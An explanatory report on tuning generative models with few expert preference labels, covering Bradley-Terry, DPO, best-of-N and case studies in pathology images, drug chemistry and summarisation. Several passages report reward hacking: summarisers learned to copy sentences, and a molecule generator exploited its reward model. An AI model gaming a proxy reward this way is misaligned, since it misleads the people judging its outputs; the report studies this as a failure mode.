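# Tuning generative models to expert preferences with few labels

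## Preference optimisation and the problem of few expert labels

A generative model produces text, images, molecules or other outputs by sampling from a probability distribution fitted to examples. Preference optimisation trains such a model further on people's judgements of its outputs, so that it produces outputs they prefer. Developers use it when people can recognise quality but can't write a formula for it. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on the technique, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

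Preference optimisation usually relies on tens of thousands of judgements from hired general raters. A pathologist, chemist or radiologist may have time to give only a few hundred, and methods developed with the larger number may not work with so few.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the standard procedure to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. The procedure starts from a base model, often one that has already had some training on good examples written by people. The developers sample several outputs from it for each of a set of prompts and ask people which output is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements,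 and adjust the generative model so that its outputs score highly without straying far from what the base model would have produced. An expert label is one judgement by one domain expert on one output or one pair of outputs, and a comparison is a label that picks the better of two outputs.

### From comparisons to a score

A comparison is a choice, and training needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

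P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose two draft radiology reports have scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, that a radiologist would choose the better draft. Even careful radiologists would therefore choose the worse one about 27 times in 100. A difference of 3 would raise the probability to 0.95. Adding 5 to both scores would not change the probability, because it depends only on the difference.

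The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. Training makes the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −ln P for each one. In the radiology example, the penalty is 0.31 if the expert chose the first draft and 1.31 if the expert chose the second, so an unlikely label changes the scores more than a likely one. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of outputs that no expert has read. It is a proxy for the experts, and the difference between what it scores highly and what they prefer is called proxy error.

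Using a single scale assumes that one set of scores can represent every expert's preferences. If half the experts want a short report and half want a complete one, the best-fitting difference in score between a short and a complete draft is zero, the same as for two drafts that nobody can tell apart.

### Optimising against the score

With a reward model in hand, the developers tune the generative model to maximise

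average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y an output sampled from the tuned model π, and π₀ the base model. KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the tuned model has moved. It is the average, over the tuned model's own outputs, of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), and it is zero when the two models give every output the same probability. If the base model chooses evenly between two phrasings and the tuned model picks one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The coefficient β sets the price of each nat. A limit on the total is a divergence budget.

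Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write that the penalty for moving away from the base model keeps the model near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, because an unconstrained model might collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since their labellers judged only its style. Experts with little time will also leave many qualities unjudged, and the penalty may be the only protection for those qualities.

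The objective has an exact solution, in which the tuned probability of an output is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

With β at 1, a one-point lead in score multiplies an output's odds over its rival by 2.7. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. A one-point error by the reward model changes the odds just as much, which is why hard optimisation can lead to overoptimisation, where higher scores go with outputs that experts judge to be worse. Developers cannot compute this solution directly for a language model, because that would require summing over every possible output. They usually approximate it with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards those that scored well.

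### DPO and best-of-N

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It rests on a piece of algebra. Solving the expression above for the score gives

r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What is left contains nothing but the two models' probabilities, and the developers can train on it directly. For a comparison in which the expert preferred A to B, the loss is

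−ln σ( β · ln[π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β · ln[π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), averaged over all comparisons. In words, the loss is small when tuning has raised the probability of the preferred output, relative to the base model, by more than that of the rejected one. Before training both ratios equal 1 and every comparison has a loss of 0.69. Each update then makes A more probable and B less, with the largest steps on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Without that weighting, Rafailov and colleagues found, the model can degenerate.

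Best-of-N draws N outputs from the base model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the base model's parameters. The selection still changes the distribution of outputs a user sees. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this distribution's divergence from the base model is at most ln N − (N−1)/N, which much of the literature had given as the exact value. The bound is 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. It is close to the true divergence when every output is so improbable that N draws rarely repeat, as is normal for a page of text. It can be far too high when few answers are possible. For example, with two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large N becomes.

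Beirami and colleagues also showed that the win rate of best-of-N against the base model, the share of comparisons in which its output is better, cannot exceed N/(N+1). This is because a single draw from the base model has one chance in N+1 of beating the N draws that best-of-N chooses from. The limit is 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16. The theorem compares outputs by the reward model's score, so the win rate as judged by experts can be lower if that score is an imperfect proxy for their preferences. Best-of-N is practical for a small project because there is no training run to go wrong and the developers can change N at any time, but it requires generating N outputs for each one requested.

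### Why expert judgement is different

Human preference data is expensive even when the raters are not specialists. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, as a smaller one. He expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches while they are still refining the instructions. This only works if the vendor can supply more raters, and a hospital with three specialists in a rare tumour cannot get more. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, identify the cost of preference data as the bottleneck in preference optimisation, especially in expert domains.

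Expert labels also become less useful as models change. According to Lambert, preference data works best when the outputs come from the model being trained or a similar one, because different models tend to produce different outputs. When this happens, large laboratories simply collect new labels. Each comparison also carries limited information, because it shows only that one output is better than the other, and both may be wrong.

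General raters may not be a good substitute for experts, because the two groups can prefer different outputs. The clearest evidence comes from creative writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed pairs of passages in the style of well-known authors to 28 readers from graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. A trained writer had written one passage in each pair and a language model the other, and the readers didn't know which was which. When the models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages on writing quality (an odds ratio of 0.13 for the machine text, where 1 would mean no preference), while the general readers preferred the machine passages (1.82). Tuning a model on the general readers' comparisons would therefore have pushed it towards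 writing that the trained readers disliked. The trained readers also agreed with one another far more, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08 for the general readers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Trained readers were less likely to favour text that a detector flagged as machine-made, while general readers did not penalise it at all. Stylistic features, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for 16% of the effect among trained readers. Replacing these experts with a checklist of clichés would therefore miss most of what they reacted to. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also found that lay and expert readers differ, with one cluster of mostly lay readers who weigh readability and richness of language and another of mostly experts who weigh theme and expressive style.

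One reason for caution is that the trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study had also written the human passages, although none judged their own. Another is that both trained and lay readers preferred the machine text after the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which analyses majority votes from a comparison of this kind, puts the gap between expert and lay preferences for writing quality at 38.7 percentage points with prompting and 6.7 after fine-tuning. Expert labels seem to be most useful while the outputs still contain flaws that only experts notice. Literary preferences may also be a poor guide to technical fields such as histology. The gap is plausibly wider there, because a lay reader can form a view of a paragraph but cannot tell that a fluent report gives the wrong tumour grade.

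### Three uses for one budget

A project needs expert labels not only to train the model but also to measure how often the experts agree and to test the result. Measuring agreement requires several experts to judge the same outputs. Without that measurement, a reward model that matches 70% of one expert's choices could be poor or nearly as good as the experts' own consistency allows. Testing requires new judgements on outputs from the tuned model.

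These uses compete more sharply than in a large project. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five labellers each to estimate agreement, which was a minor overhead at their scale. Under the same rule, 1,000 labels would cover about 830 queries, and the 42 repeated ones would take some 210 labels, a fifth of the total, for an estimate of agreement based on 42 items. Those labels can still be used for training afterwards, but five opinions on one output generally give the reward model less information about the range of outputs than one opinion on each of five.

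Test labels are harder to share. Developers cannot collect them in advance, because the outputs to be labelled do not exist until tuning is over. For a sound test, the labels should also come from people other than those whose preferences the model was tuned to fit. A project with four experts therefore has to divide both its experts and its labels between training and testing before anyone knows whether the training share is large enough.

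### What counts as reliable

A higher score from the reward model proves little, since tuning raises it by design. A procedure for tuning on expert preferences is reliable if it passes three tests:

- Experts who supplied none of the training labels prefer the new outputs to the base model's, by a margin larger than chance.
- The result recurs when the developers rerun the procedure.
- The tuned model has lost no quality that the labels left out.

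The requirement of independent experts addresses a problem that Ziegler and colleagues met in their own work, where they called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who had trained it. They told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying, and the tuned models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. On one dataset the labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. Fresh raters with the same instructions and the same shortcuts might well have agreed, so the standard a judge applies has to be independent too.

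Models tuned on one group's preferences can also suit people outside that group, at least with general raters. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. In a related experiment, their reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside the training group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for those inside it. But about 40 people had supplied the labels, and with only two or three labellers, one person's quirks make up much more of the signal.

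Whether a result recurs across runs matters because runs that look similar can behave differently. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, changing only the random seeds. Their accuracy on held-out comparisons differed by about a percentage point or less. Yet two models that started from different pretraining runs ranked different outputs first among the same 16 more than half the time, on both a summarisation and a dialogue task. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used repeated rounds of DPO with AI models as judges, and reports that whole runs collapsed. In one setting, a small model, Gemma-2B, lost an average of 9.55 points on general benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 15.90, because some seeds failed badly and others did not.

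Training is not always this unstable. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.5 points across three seeds, for both ordinary DPO and its own variant. Those reruns changed the data order and the starting values of one layer but kept the base model's weights fixed, so they measure the noise in training. The results of a project with 300 labels from two experts also depend on which experts it found and which outputs they saw, and retraining on the same labels cannot measure that variation.

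The last test checks whether tuning has damaged the model's other abilities. Ouyang and colleagues observed an "alignment tax": as their labellers' ratings of the model rose, it got worse at some standard tasks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the tuning greatly reduced these losses without lowering the ratings. Oh and colleagues saw a more extreme version with a weak AI judge, whose win rates often passed 90% while benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points, a drop that win rates alone would not have revealed. General benchmarks detect this kind of collapse, but they would not show that a pathology model had stopped mentioning rare findings. To detect that, the developers need a list of the qualities they want to keep. They have to draw it up with the experts before tuning, which takes more of the experts' time.

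## How many labels earlier studies used and what they gained

Few groups seem to have both trained models on labels from domain experts and reported how the gain varied with the number of labels. Those that did used between 50 and about 5,000 labels. The smallest gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In the largest, an expert accepted an image generator's outputs three and a half times as often as before. The number of labels explains only part of this variation.

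### One pathologist and 3,936 images of bone-marrow cells

Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*, tuned a model that generates microscope images of single bone-marrow cells. Classifying such cells is a step in diagnosing blood cancers, and generated images could supplement the scarce data used to train software for this task. The base model was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. It was trained on 2,048 real images, 128 for each of 16 cell types, and could generate whichever type the user requested. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels.

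Many of the base model's cells looked convincing but were biologically wrong, for instance because the nucleus had the wrong shape for that type of cell. An expert pathologist labelled 3,936 of them, between 213 and 256 per cell type, as plausible or implausible. An image was implausible if it violated any of seven criteria, including cell size, nucleus shape and cytoplasm colour. The pathologist did not record which criterion an image violated, so the reward model received no information about why it had failed. Sun and colleagues chose this quick labelling format because the pathologist's time limited how many labels they could collect.

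They built the reward model on a network already trained to distinguish cell types. That network converted each image into a list of numbers, and a smaller network used the list and the requested cell type to predict the pathologist's label. They also created extra labels without the pathologist by giving each real image a random cell type and labelling it implausible if that type was wrong, which happens about 15 times in 16. These labels added good images paired with the wrong cell type to the pathologist's set, which mostly covered flawed images of the right one.

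For the tuning itself, they used neither reinforcement learning nor DPO. They used reward-weighted fine-tuning, which minimises

−average of r(x, c) · ln π(x|c) over generated images − β_r · average of ln π(x|c) over real images

where x is an image, c the requested cell type, r the predicted plausibility on a scale from 0 to 1, and β_r the weight given to the real images. (The paper codes implausible images as 1, so anyone reusing its formula has to reverse the score first.) In words, the model trains on its own earlier images, and each one counts in proportion to its predicted plausibility. The real images keep the model anchored to what cells look like. An exact fit to this loss would give

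π(x|c) ∝ r(x, c) · π₀(x|c) + β_r · p(x|c)

where π₀ is the base model and p the distribution of real images.

Reward weighting changes the model far more gently than the KL-penalised objective can. If we ignore the real images and compare two images that the base model generates equally often, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, reward weighting makes the better one nine times as likely as the worse one, while the KL-penalised objective with β at 0.1 would make it about 3,000 times as likely. Even a perfect reward model, which scored every plausible image 1 and every other image 0, would only remove the base model's implausible images. If 38% of the base model's images were plausible, the divergence would be −ln 0.38, or 0.97 nats, about the bound for best-of-6. The generated images also come from a fixed set made by the base model, according to the pseudocode that Sun and colleagues added to the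 conference version. The reward model therefore scored images much like those the pathologist had labelled, which probably made the procedure less sensitive to the reward model's errors.

Sun and colleagues generated 400 images with the base model and 400 with the tuned model, 25 per cell type from each, and asked an expert pathologist to judge whether each image was plausible. The share of plausible images rose from 21% to 75%. Every cell type improved, but the gains varied widely. The share rose from 16% to 100% for basophils, a rare white blood cell, but only from 12% to 40% for monocytes.

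The images also became more varied, although none of the labels concerned variety. Coverage, the share of real images that have a generated image close by, rose from 57% to 85%, which suggests that the tuned model did not raise its pass rate by repeating a few safe images. When Sun and colleagues replaced the pathologist with an automatic signal from a cell-type classifier, coverage reached only 61%, and recall, a related measure of variety, fell from 52% to 44%. The pathologist's labels evidently contained information that the names of the cell types did not.

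The tuned model's images were also more useful as training data. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on images from each source and tested them on real cells not used in training. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found. The classifier trained on the base model's images scored 60.3, and the one trained on real images scored 79.0. Tuning on the pathologist's labels alone raised the score to 71.8, and adding the relabelled real images raised it to 75.8. About a quarter of the total improvement therefore came from labels that required no work from the pathologist.

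The researchers then repeated the classifier experiment with none, 10%, 50% and all of the pathologist's labels. Every accuracy measure rose with the number of labels, and 10% of them (about 394 labels, or 25 per cell type) already had a marked effect. This is the most encouraging result for a project with a few hundred labels, but it comes only from the classifier experiment. Sun and colleagues do not report having an expert judge the images from the 394-label model, so the share that a pathologist would have accepted is unknown.

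### Doubts about the rise from 21% to 75%

The 21% in the final test is hard to reconcile with the labelling round, in which the pathologist accepted 1,484 of the base model's 3,936 images (38%). Chance cannot explain the difference, because with a true pass rate of 38%, the rate in a sample of 400 images should be within about five points of that. The mix of cell types cannot explain it either, since weighting all 16 types equally gives 37% for the labelling round.

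The drop was also uneven, with the pass rate falling for 11 cell types and holding steady or rising for five. The share of plausible myelocytes, white blood cells at an intermediate stage of development, fell from 51% to 8%, and that of one type of immature red blood cell fell from 55% to 20%. But mast cells rose from 34% to 40%, and basophils from 14% to 16%. This pattern fits a change of view about particular cells better than a general increase in strictness, which would probably have lowered the pass rate for nearly every type. A different person may have judged the test, or the same person's standard may have shifted after thousands of images. A change in how the researchers sampled the images could also have contributed.

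Sun and colleagues do not explain the difference in either version of the paper, or say whether the final judge was the pathologist who had supplied the labels. They interpret the gain as evidence that the model had learned "the pathologist preferences", which is a narrower claim than saying that pathologists in general would accept three-quarters of the images.

The comparison between the two models can still be valid if the standard changed, because the same expert judged both sets of images in the same test. But it depends on the expert not knowing which model had produced each image, and the paper does not mention blinding. The gain would be 37 points instead of 54 if measured from the 38% in the labelling round, which would still be a large effect. If the final judge was stricter than the one who supplied the labels, the 75% is somewhat reassuring, since the tuned model did well against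 a standard it had not trained on.

The figures for single cell types are much less certain. With 25 images, a pass rate of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 59%. Sun and colleagues also give only one figure per model and don't report how much it would vary if they repeated the training. The classifier experiment is their best evidence against these doubts, because groups of pathologists had agreed on the cell types of the real images used to test it, so the result doesn't depend on one person's idea of a plausible cell.

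The paper does not compare tuning with keeping the base model and discarding images that get low reward-model scores, a comparison that would matter to a small project. Such filtering could work because the base model has a pass rate of 21%, or about one plausible image in every five attempts. The study therefore shows that the labels were useful, but not that tuning was the best use for them.

### Thirty-five chemists and 5,000 comparisons

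Medicinal chemists rely partly on intuition to decide which molecules to make and test. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) tried to capture that intuition with over 5,000 comparisons from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis. They asked the chemists to imagine an early search for drug candidates and choose which of two molecules they would follow up. They kept the question vague so that the chemists would answer quickly and could apply their usual criteria.

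The reward model used the same kind of formula as Bradley-Terry but, unlike the pathologist's reward model, was not pretrained. It was a small neural network whose inputs were a count of the chemical fragments in each molecule and a list of calculated properties. It learned everything else from the comparisons.

Choung and colleagues measured the model's accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a chemist chose the left-hand molecule in one pair and the right-hand molecule in another. AUROC is the probability that the model favours the left-hand molecule more strongly in the first pair than in the second. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model reached about 0.60 with 1,000 comparisons and passed 0.74 with 5,000, a gain of about 0.06 for each doubling of the data.

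These figures come from cross-validation, in which the researchers repeatedly trained on four-fifths of the comparisons and tested on the rest. Performance was still rising at 5,000 comparisons, and Choung and colleagues take this as a hint that more data would have helped. But when they tested on pairs from two earlier pilot rounds, which they never used for training, performance rose over the first three batches of 1,000 and then stayed near 0.75. They suggest that the small number of pilot pairs may explain why it levelled off.

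The cross-validation pairs also changed with each batch, while the pilot pairs stayed the same. After the first batch, the researchers chose pairs the model was uncertain about, so each batch changed the mix of test pairs as well as adding training data. Neither curve shows whether another 5,000 comparisons would have been worth the chemists' time, but both show that a model trained from scratch on 1,000 expert comparisons predicted new ones only a little better than chance.

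The pilot rounds also tested how consistently the chemists chose. Nine chemists took part in one round and 14 in the other. Everyone in a round saw the same 200 pairs, plus 20 repeated pairs with the order and the position on the screen changed. Agreement between chemists, measured by kappa, was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. The chemists' agreement with their own earlier choices was 0.60 and 0.59. One chemist repeated every choice in both rounds, and another had a kappa of 0.16 in the second, though 20 repeated pairs are few for judging one person. The reward model's failures to predict the chemists' choices were therefore partly due to inconsistency in the labels.

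After the first pilot, chemists complained that some pairs made them choose between two obviously bad molecules. The researchers removed such pairs, but agreement was lower in the second round. The group of chemists had also changed, so the two figures don't show what effect the removal had.

Measuring agreement this way took a lot of expert time. If all the chemists finished their 220 pairs, the two pilots used 5,060 judgements, about as many as the whole training set. Choung and colleagues reused the pilot data for validation, and the results made them confident enough to drop repetition in the main study, where no two chemists saw the same pair. From then on, they treated all 35 chemists as a single judge. This let them cover many more molecules, but we can't tell from the training data which chemists' preferences the model learned.

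There is some evidence that the scores contain information that existing formulas don't capture. Their correlation with standard calculated properties never rose much above 0.4. They also separated approved drugs from computer-enumerated molecules better than QED, a widely used measure of drug-likeness. Part of that advantage came from size, because the approved drugs were much larger. When the researchers restricted the comparison to smaller molecules, QED also separated the groups well.

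The study has much less evidence on whether the comparisons improved a generative model. Choung and colleagues connected the reward model to a pretrained generator that writes molecules as strings of text, and tuned it to produce 500 molecules with good scores and 500 with bad ones. They looked at examples themselves and saw features common in drugs in the well-scored molecules, and long flexible chains and reactive groups in the badly scored ones. No independent chemist compared the tuned generator's molecules with those of the base model, so this part of the study has no win rate.

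The researchers found it useful to constrain the optimisation, or to stop it, once scores approached the limits of the range in their data, about 9 in either direction. Beyond that point the generator produced odd and sometimes chemically invalid molecules. They attribute this to the generator exploiting the reward model in regions of chemistry where that model had no training examples. So 5,000 comparisons from 35 experts were enough to rank ordinary molecules usefully, but not to make the score safe to maximise. In the Novartis projects that Choung and colleagues describe, the score is used mainly to filter large sets of candidates, which is closer to best-of-N than to tuning.

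### Fifty pairs on top of a pretrained score

If an untrained network needed most of the 5,000 comparisons to learn basic chemistry, pretraining could reduce the number an expert has to supply. Neeser, Correia and Schwaller (2023), in *FSscore*, tested this idea on a narrower question, how difficult a molecule is to make. They first trained a model on a large collection of published reactions, assuming that the product of a reaction is harder to make than its ingredients, so every reaction supplied comparisons without an expert. The pretrained model ranked 90.5% of unseen reaction pairs correctly. They then fine-tuned it on small sets of pairs from the area of chemistry they were interested in, and they write that 20 to 50 pairs can be enough.

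The most impressive figure behind this claim is an AUROC of 0.992 after fine-tuning on 50 pairs. The labels came from a published test set, not from chemists who judged the molecules for the study. Every hard molecule in that set contains an atom that bridges two rings, so the model had to learn only one visible pattern, and 50 examples were enough. In another experiment, the labels came from a rule that marked a molecule with a specified three-dimensional arrangement as harder than the same molecule without one. Both experiments show that a pretrained model can learn a simple distinction quickly, but an expert who can state such a distinction as a rule doesn't need to label examples of it.

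The experiment that resembles a real expert project went less well. It used PROTACs, which are large molecules designed to make a cell destroy a chosen protein. They are often easier to make than their size suggests, because chemists can build the three parts separately and join them, but existing scores tend not to reflect this. After fine-tuning on 50 pairs labelled by human experts, the model's accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.57 and its AUROC from 0.43 to 0.52, both close to chance. The experts had labelled 100 pairs, so at most 50 remained for testing, and a four-point gain in accuracy on 50 pairs is two more correct answers. The model barely learned to tell one PROTAC from another, but it did start to score PROTACs as a group as easier to make, in line with the experts' general view.

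A larger set produced a clearer gain. Neeser and colleagues took molecules whose complexity chemists had rated for an earlier study and turned the average ratings into pairs. With 50 pairs, the fine-tuned model still did worse than the SA score, a standard rule-based formula. With 500 pairs, it did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.84 with the chemists' ratings, compared with 0.80 for the SA score. The researchers obtained the 500 pairs by using molecules in several pairs each. In other experiments they ran, reusing molecules this way improved results on the target set but made the model worse at ranking the reactions from its pretraining.

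They also used the fine-tuned score to steer a molecule generator, making this one of the few studies to test how expert labels affect generated outputs. The generator had learned to design molecules that fit a protein targeted by antipsychotic drugs, but the molecules tended to be hard to make. When the researchers tuned it with FSscore, they found at least 40% of its molecules in a commercial catalogue, compared with 17% when they tuned it with the SA score. However, the fit to the protein got somewhat worse.

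Checking whether a molecule is in a catalogue is an unusually objective test, because a molecule on sale can certainly be made. But the same experiment makes it harder to credit the experts for the results, because a second version of FSscore performed about as well without human labels. It learned from pairs that matched generated molecules with similar ones from the catalogue. Of its molecules, 73% passed a set of common drug filters, compared with 69% for the expert-tuned version and 13% for the SA score. Experts' time is therefore probably better spent on questions that can't be answered from a database. The main text does not give the number of expert labels used in this experiment.

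### What doubling the data did in 2020

The best-known curve of accuracy against label count comes from a project with far more data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers hired contractors as labellers and trained and monitored them closely. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

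Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, which is three doublings, therefore added about 3.3 points, or one point per 17,000 extra labels on average. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by about 1.8 points and required no extra labels. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the one with 6.7 billion was already approaching the accuracy of a single human labeller.

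The flatness of this curve is encouraging for someone with 500 expert labels, though Stiennon and colleagues did not test fewer than 8,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on 8,000 had most of the accuracy of one trained on eight times as many. If the same trend continued down to 1,000 comparisons, accuracy would fall by only another 3.3 points, but learning curves usually get steeper at the low end, as the chemists' curve did. Stiennon and colleagues also mention an earlier project in which Böhm and colleagues tuned a model using human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. People preferred its summaries to those of a model tuned on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. This suggests that a few thousand labels can be enough to beat a crude automatic measure, which is easier than beating a good base model.

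When a 1.3-billion-parameter model was tuned on the full dataset of human feedback, labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times its size, trained only on examples, reached 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model tuned on feedback still reached about 65% after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries. The labels took thousands of hours of work, which would probably be too expensive with radiologists.

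### The counts side by side

The table gives the main results, with the person or test that decided whether the model had improved.

| Domain | Type of label | Number of labels | Who supplied them | Gain | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone-marrow images (Sun and colleagues) | Plausible or implausible | 3,936 | One pathologist | Plausible images from 21% to 75% | An expert pathologist, possibly the same one |
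| Bone-marrow images (Sun and colleagues) | Plausible or implausible | About 394 | One pathologist | Better classifier, no expert verdict on the images | Real images with agreed cell types |
| Drug-like molecules (Choung and colleagues) | Comparison | 1,000 to 5,000 | 35 chemists | AUROC from 0.60 to 0.74 | Unseen choices by the same chemists |
| PROTACs (Neeser and colleagues) | Comparison | 50 | Experts, number not given | Accuracy from 0.53 to 0.57 | Remaining expert labels |
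| Molecular complexity (Neeser and colleagues) | Pairs made from average ratings | 500 | Chemists in an earlier study | Correlation of 0.84, against 0.80 for a formula | The chemists' average ratings |
| Reddit summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Comparison | 8,000 to 64,000 | Trained contractors | 1.1 points of accuracy per doubling | Unseen comparisons |

Only the top row shows an expert's judgment of a generative model before and after tuning. The other rows show how well a model predicts labels or how useful its outputs are for something else. Tuning needs good prediction to work, but good prediction isn't enough, as the odd molecules that Choung and colleagues encountered show.

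More recent medical work has not filled this gap. *Doctor Approved* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper, combines expert and AI feedback to generate images of skin disease, so it is difficult to tell how much each expert label contributed. *Evaluating and Improving the Effectiveness of Synthetic Chest X Rays* (2025) reports that adding generated X-rays to real ones raised a classifier's F1 score by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gain came from the extra images, and the paper suggests only that tuning the generator with a proxy model may help. In the creative-writing experiments, trained readers judged the finished passages, but the successful fine-tuning used authors' books rather than preference comparisons.

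### Why none of these numbers transfers

In these studies, pretraining affects the number of labels needed more than any other factor. The pathologist's reward model could already tell 16 cell types apart, so it only had to learn what makes a cell look wrong, while the chemists' network had to learn almost everything from their labels. The label counts in the table all come from studies published between 2020 and 2023, and current projects would usually start from much stronger models. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, found that o1-preview, a 2024 language model, answered almost twice as many chemistry questions correctly as the best of 19 human experts. A reward model built on such a model might need far fewer than 5,000 comparisons, but chemical knowledge doesn't guarantee that it would predict chemists'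 preferences accurately.

The base model matters for the same reason. Sun and colleagues tried several generators before collecting any labels and chose the one that already worked best. A classifier trained on images from one rejected alternative, a latent diffusion model, had an F1 score below 0.01, compared with 0.57 for a classifier trained on the chosen model's images. Reward weighting favours the good images a model already produces, so no number of labels would have sufficiently improved a generator that produced almost none. A few hundred labels can help to find the acceptable outputs if they make up 21% of the total at the start, but if they make up 1%, an expert would have to look at about 100 outputs to see one good example.

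Much of the remaining difference comes from how narrow the task was. The pathologist judged small pictures of one cell at a time against seven criteria, while the chemists answered a deliberately open question about molecules from a pool of 1.8 million. Neeser and colleagues kept the model and the number of pairs the same and changed the kind of molecule. Training on 50 pairs produced near-perfect accuracy on the uniform test set but achieved almost nothing on PROTACs.

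Even within one study and one kind of label, the gain per label can vary widely. Each cell type in the pathologist study had between 213 and 256 labels, yet the gain in plausible images ranged from 28 points for monocytes and mature eosinophils to 84 points for basophils. The basophil result is especially puzzling because the pathologist had accepted only 29 of 214 images, so the reward model had few good examples to learn from. But all 25 of the tuned model's basophils passed, perhaps because most of the rejected images shared a fault that was easy to detect.

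The gain from the same tuning can look large or small depending on the measure. In the pathologist study, tuning raised the share of plausible images by 54 points, coverage by 28 and a classifier's F1 score by 15. Gains in AUROC in the chemists' study are also not directly comparable with gains in accuracy in the summarisation study. The apparent gap between six points per doubling and 1.1 reflects differences in measure, pretraining and the number of labels.

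A new project can learn more from its own first few hundred labels. It can train the reward model on a quarter of them, then half, then all, and test each version on labels kept aside. But with only 100 comparisons kept aside and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus nine points. A test of that size could reveal a steep rise like the chemists', but not the 1.1 points per doubling that Stiennon and colleagues measured.

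## Measuring how far the experts agree

Before training, developers can run a pilot in which several experts judge the same outputs, to measure how often they agree. The pilot can also help show why they disagree. If the experts share a standard but sometimes misapply it, more labels will average out the errors. If they want different things, someone has to decide whose preference the model should follow.

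### Running the pilot

Suppose three radiologists each compare the same 50 pairs of draft reports, and 15 of the pairs come up a second time, for a total of 195 labels. The developers should draw the pairs at random from the kind of outputs they plan to train on, because agreement depends on how hard the choices are. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians had made for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The physicians tended to agree about clearly good or bad answers and disagree about borderline ones. A pilot with only easy pairs would make the experts look more consistent than they are.

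Each radiologist should work alone, without knowing which model wrote which draft. The software should randomize the order of the pairs and the side each draft appears on, separately for each radiologist. Otherwise, two radiologists who both pick the left-hand draft when unsure will seem to agree. The repeated pairs should come back in a later session, unmarked and with the sides swapped, so that the radiologist judges them afresh. The developers should also record who gave each label, because they can't separate the experts' preferences later without that record.

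A pilot of this size gives only rough figures. If the three radiologists agree on 70% of the pairs on average, the 95% margin of error is about nine points either way. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people rate language models' drawings, used a pilot of 30 drawings to work out how many ratings each drawing needed for a reliable average. To allow for the uncertainty, it planned for the low end of the pilot's reliability estimate, which called for 12 ratings of creativity per drawing instead of the roughly seven called for by the central estimate.

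### Raw agreement and kappa

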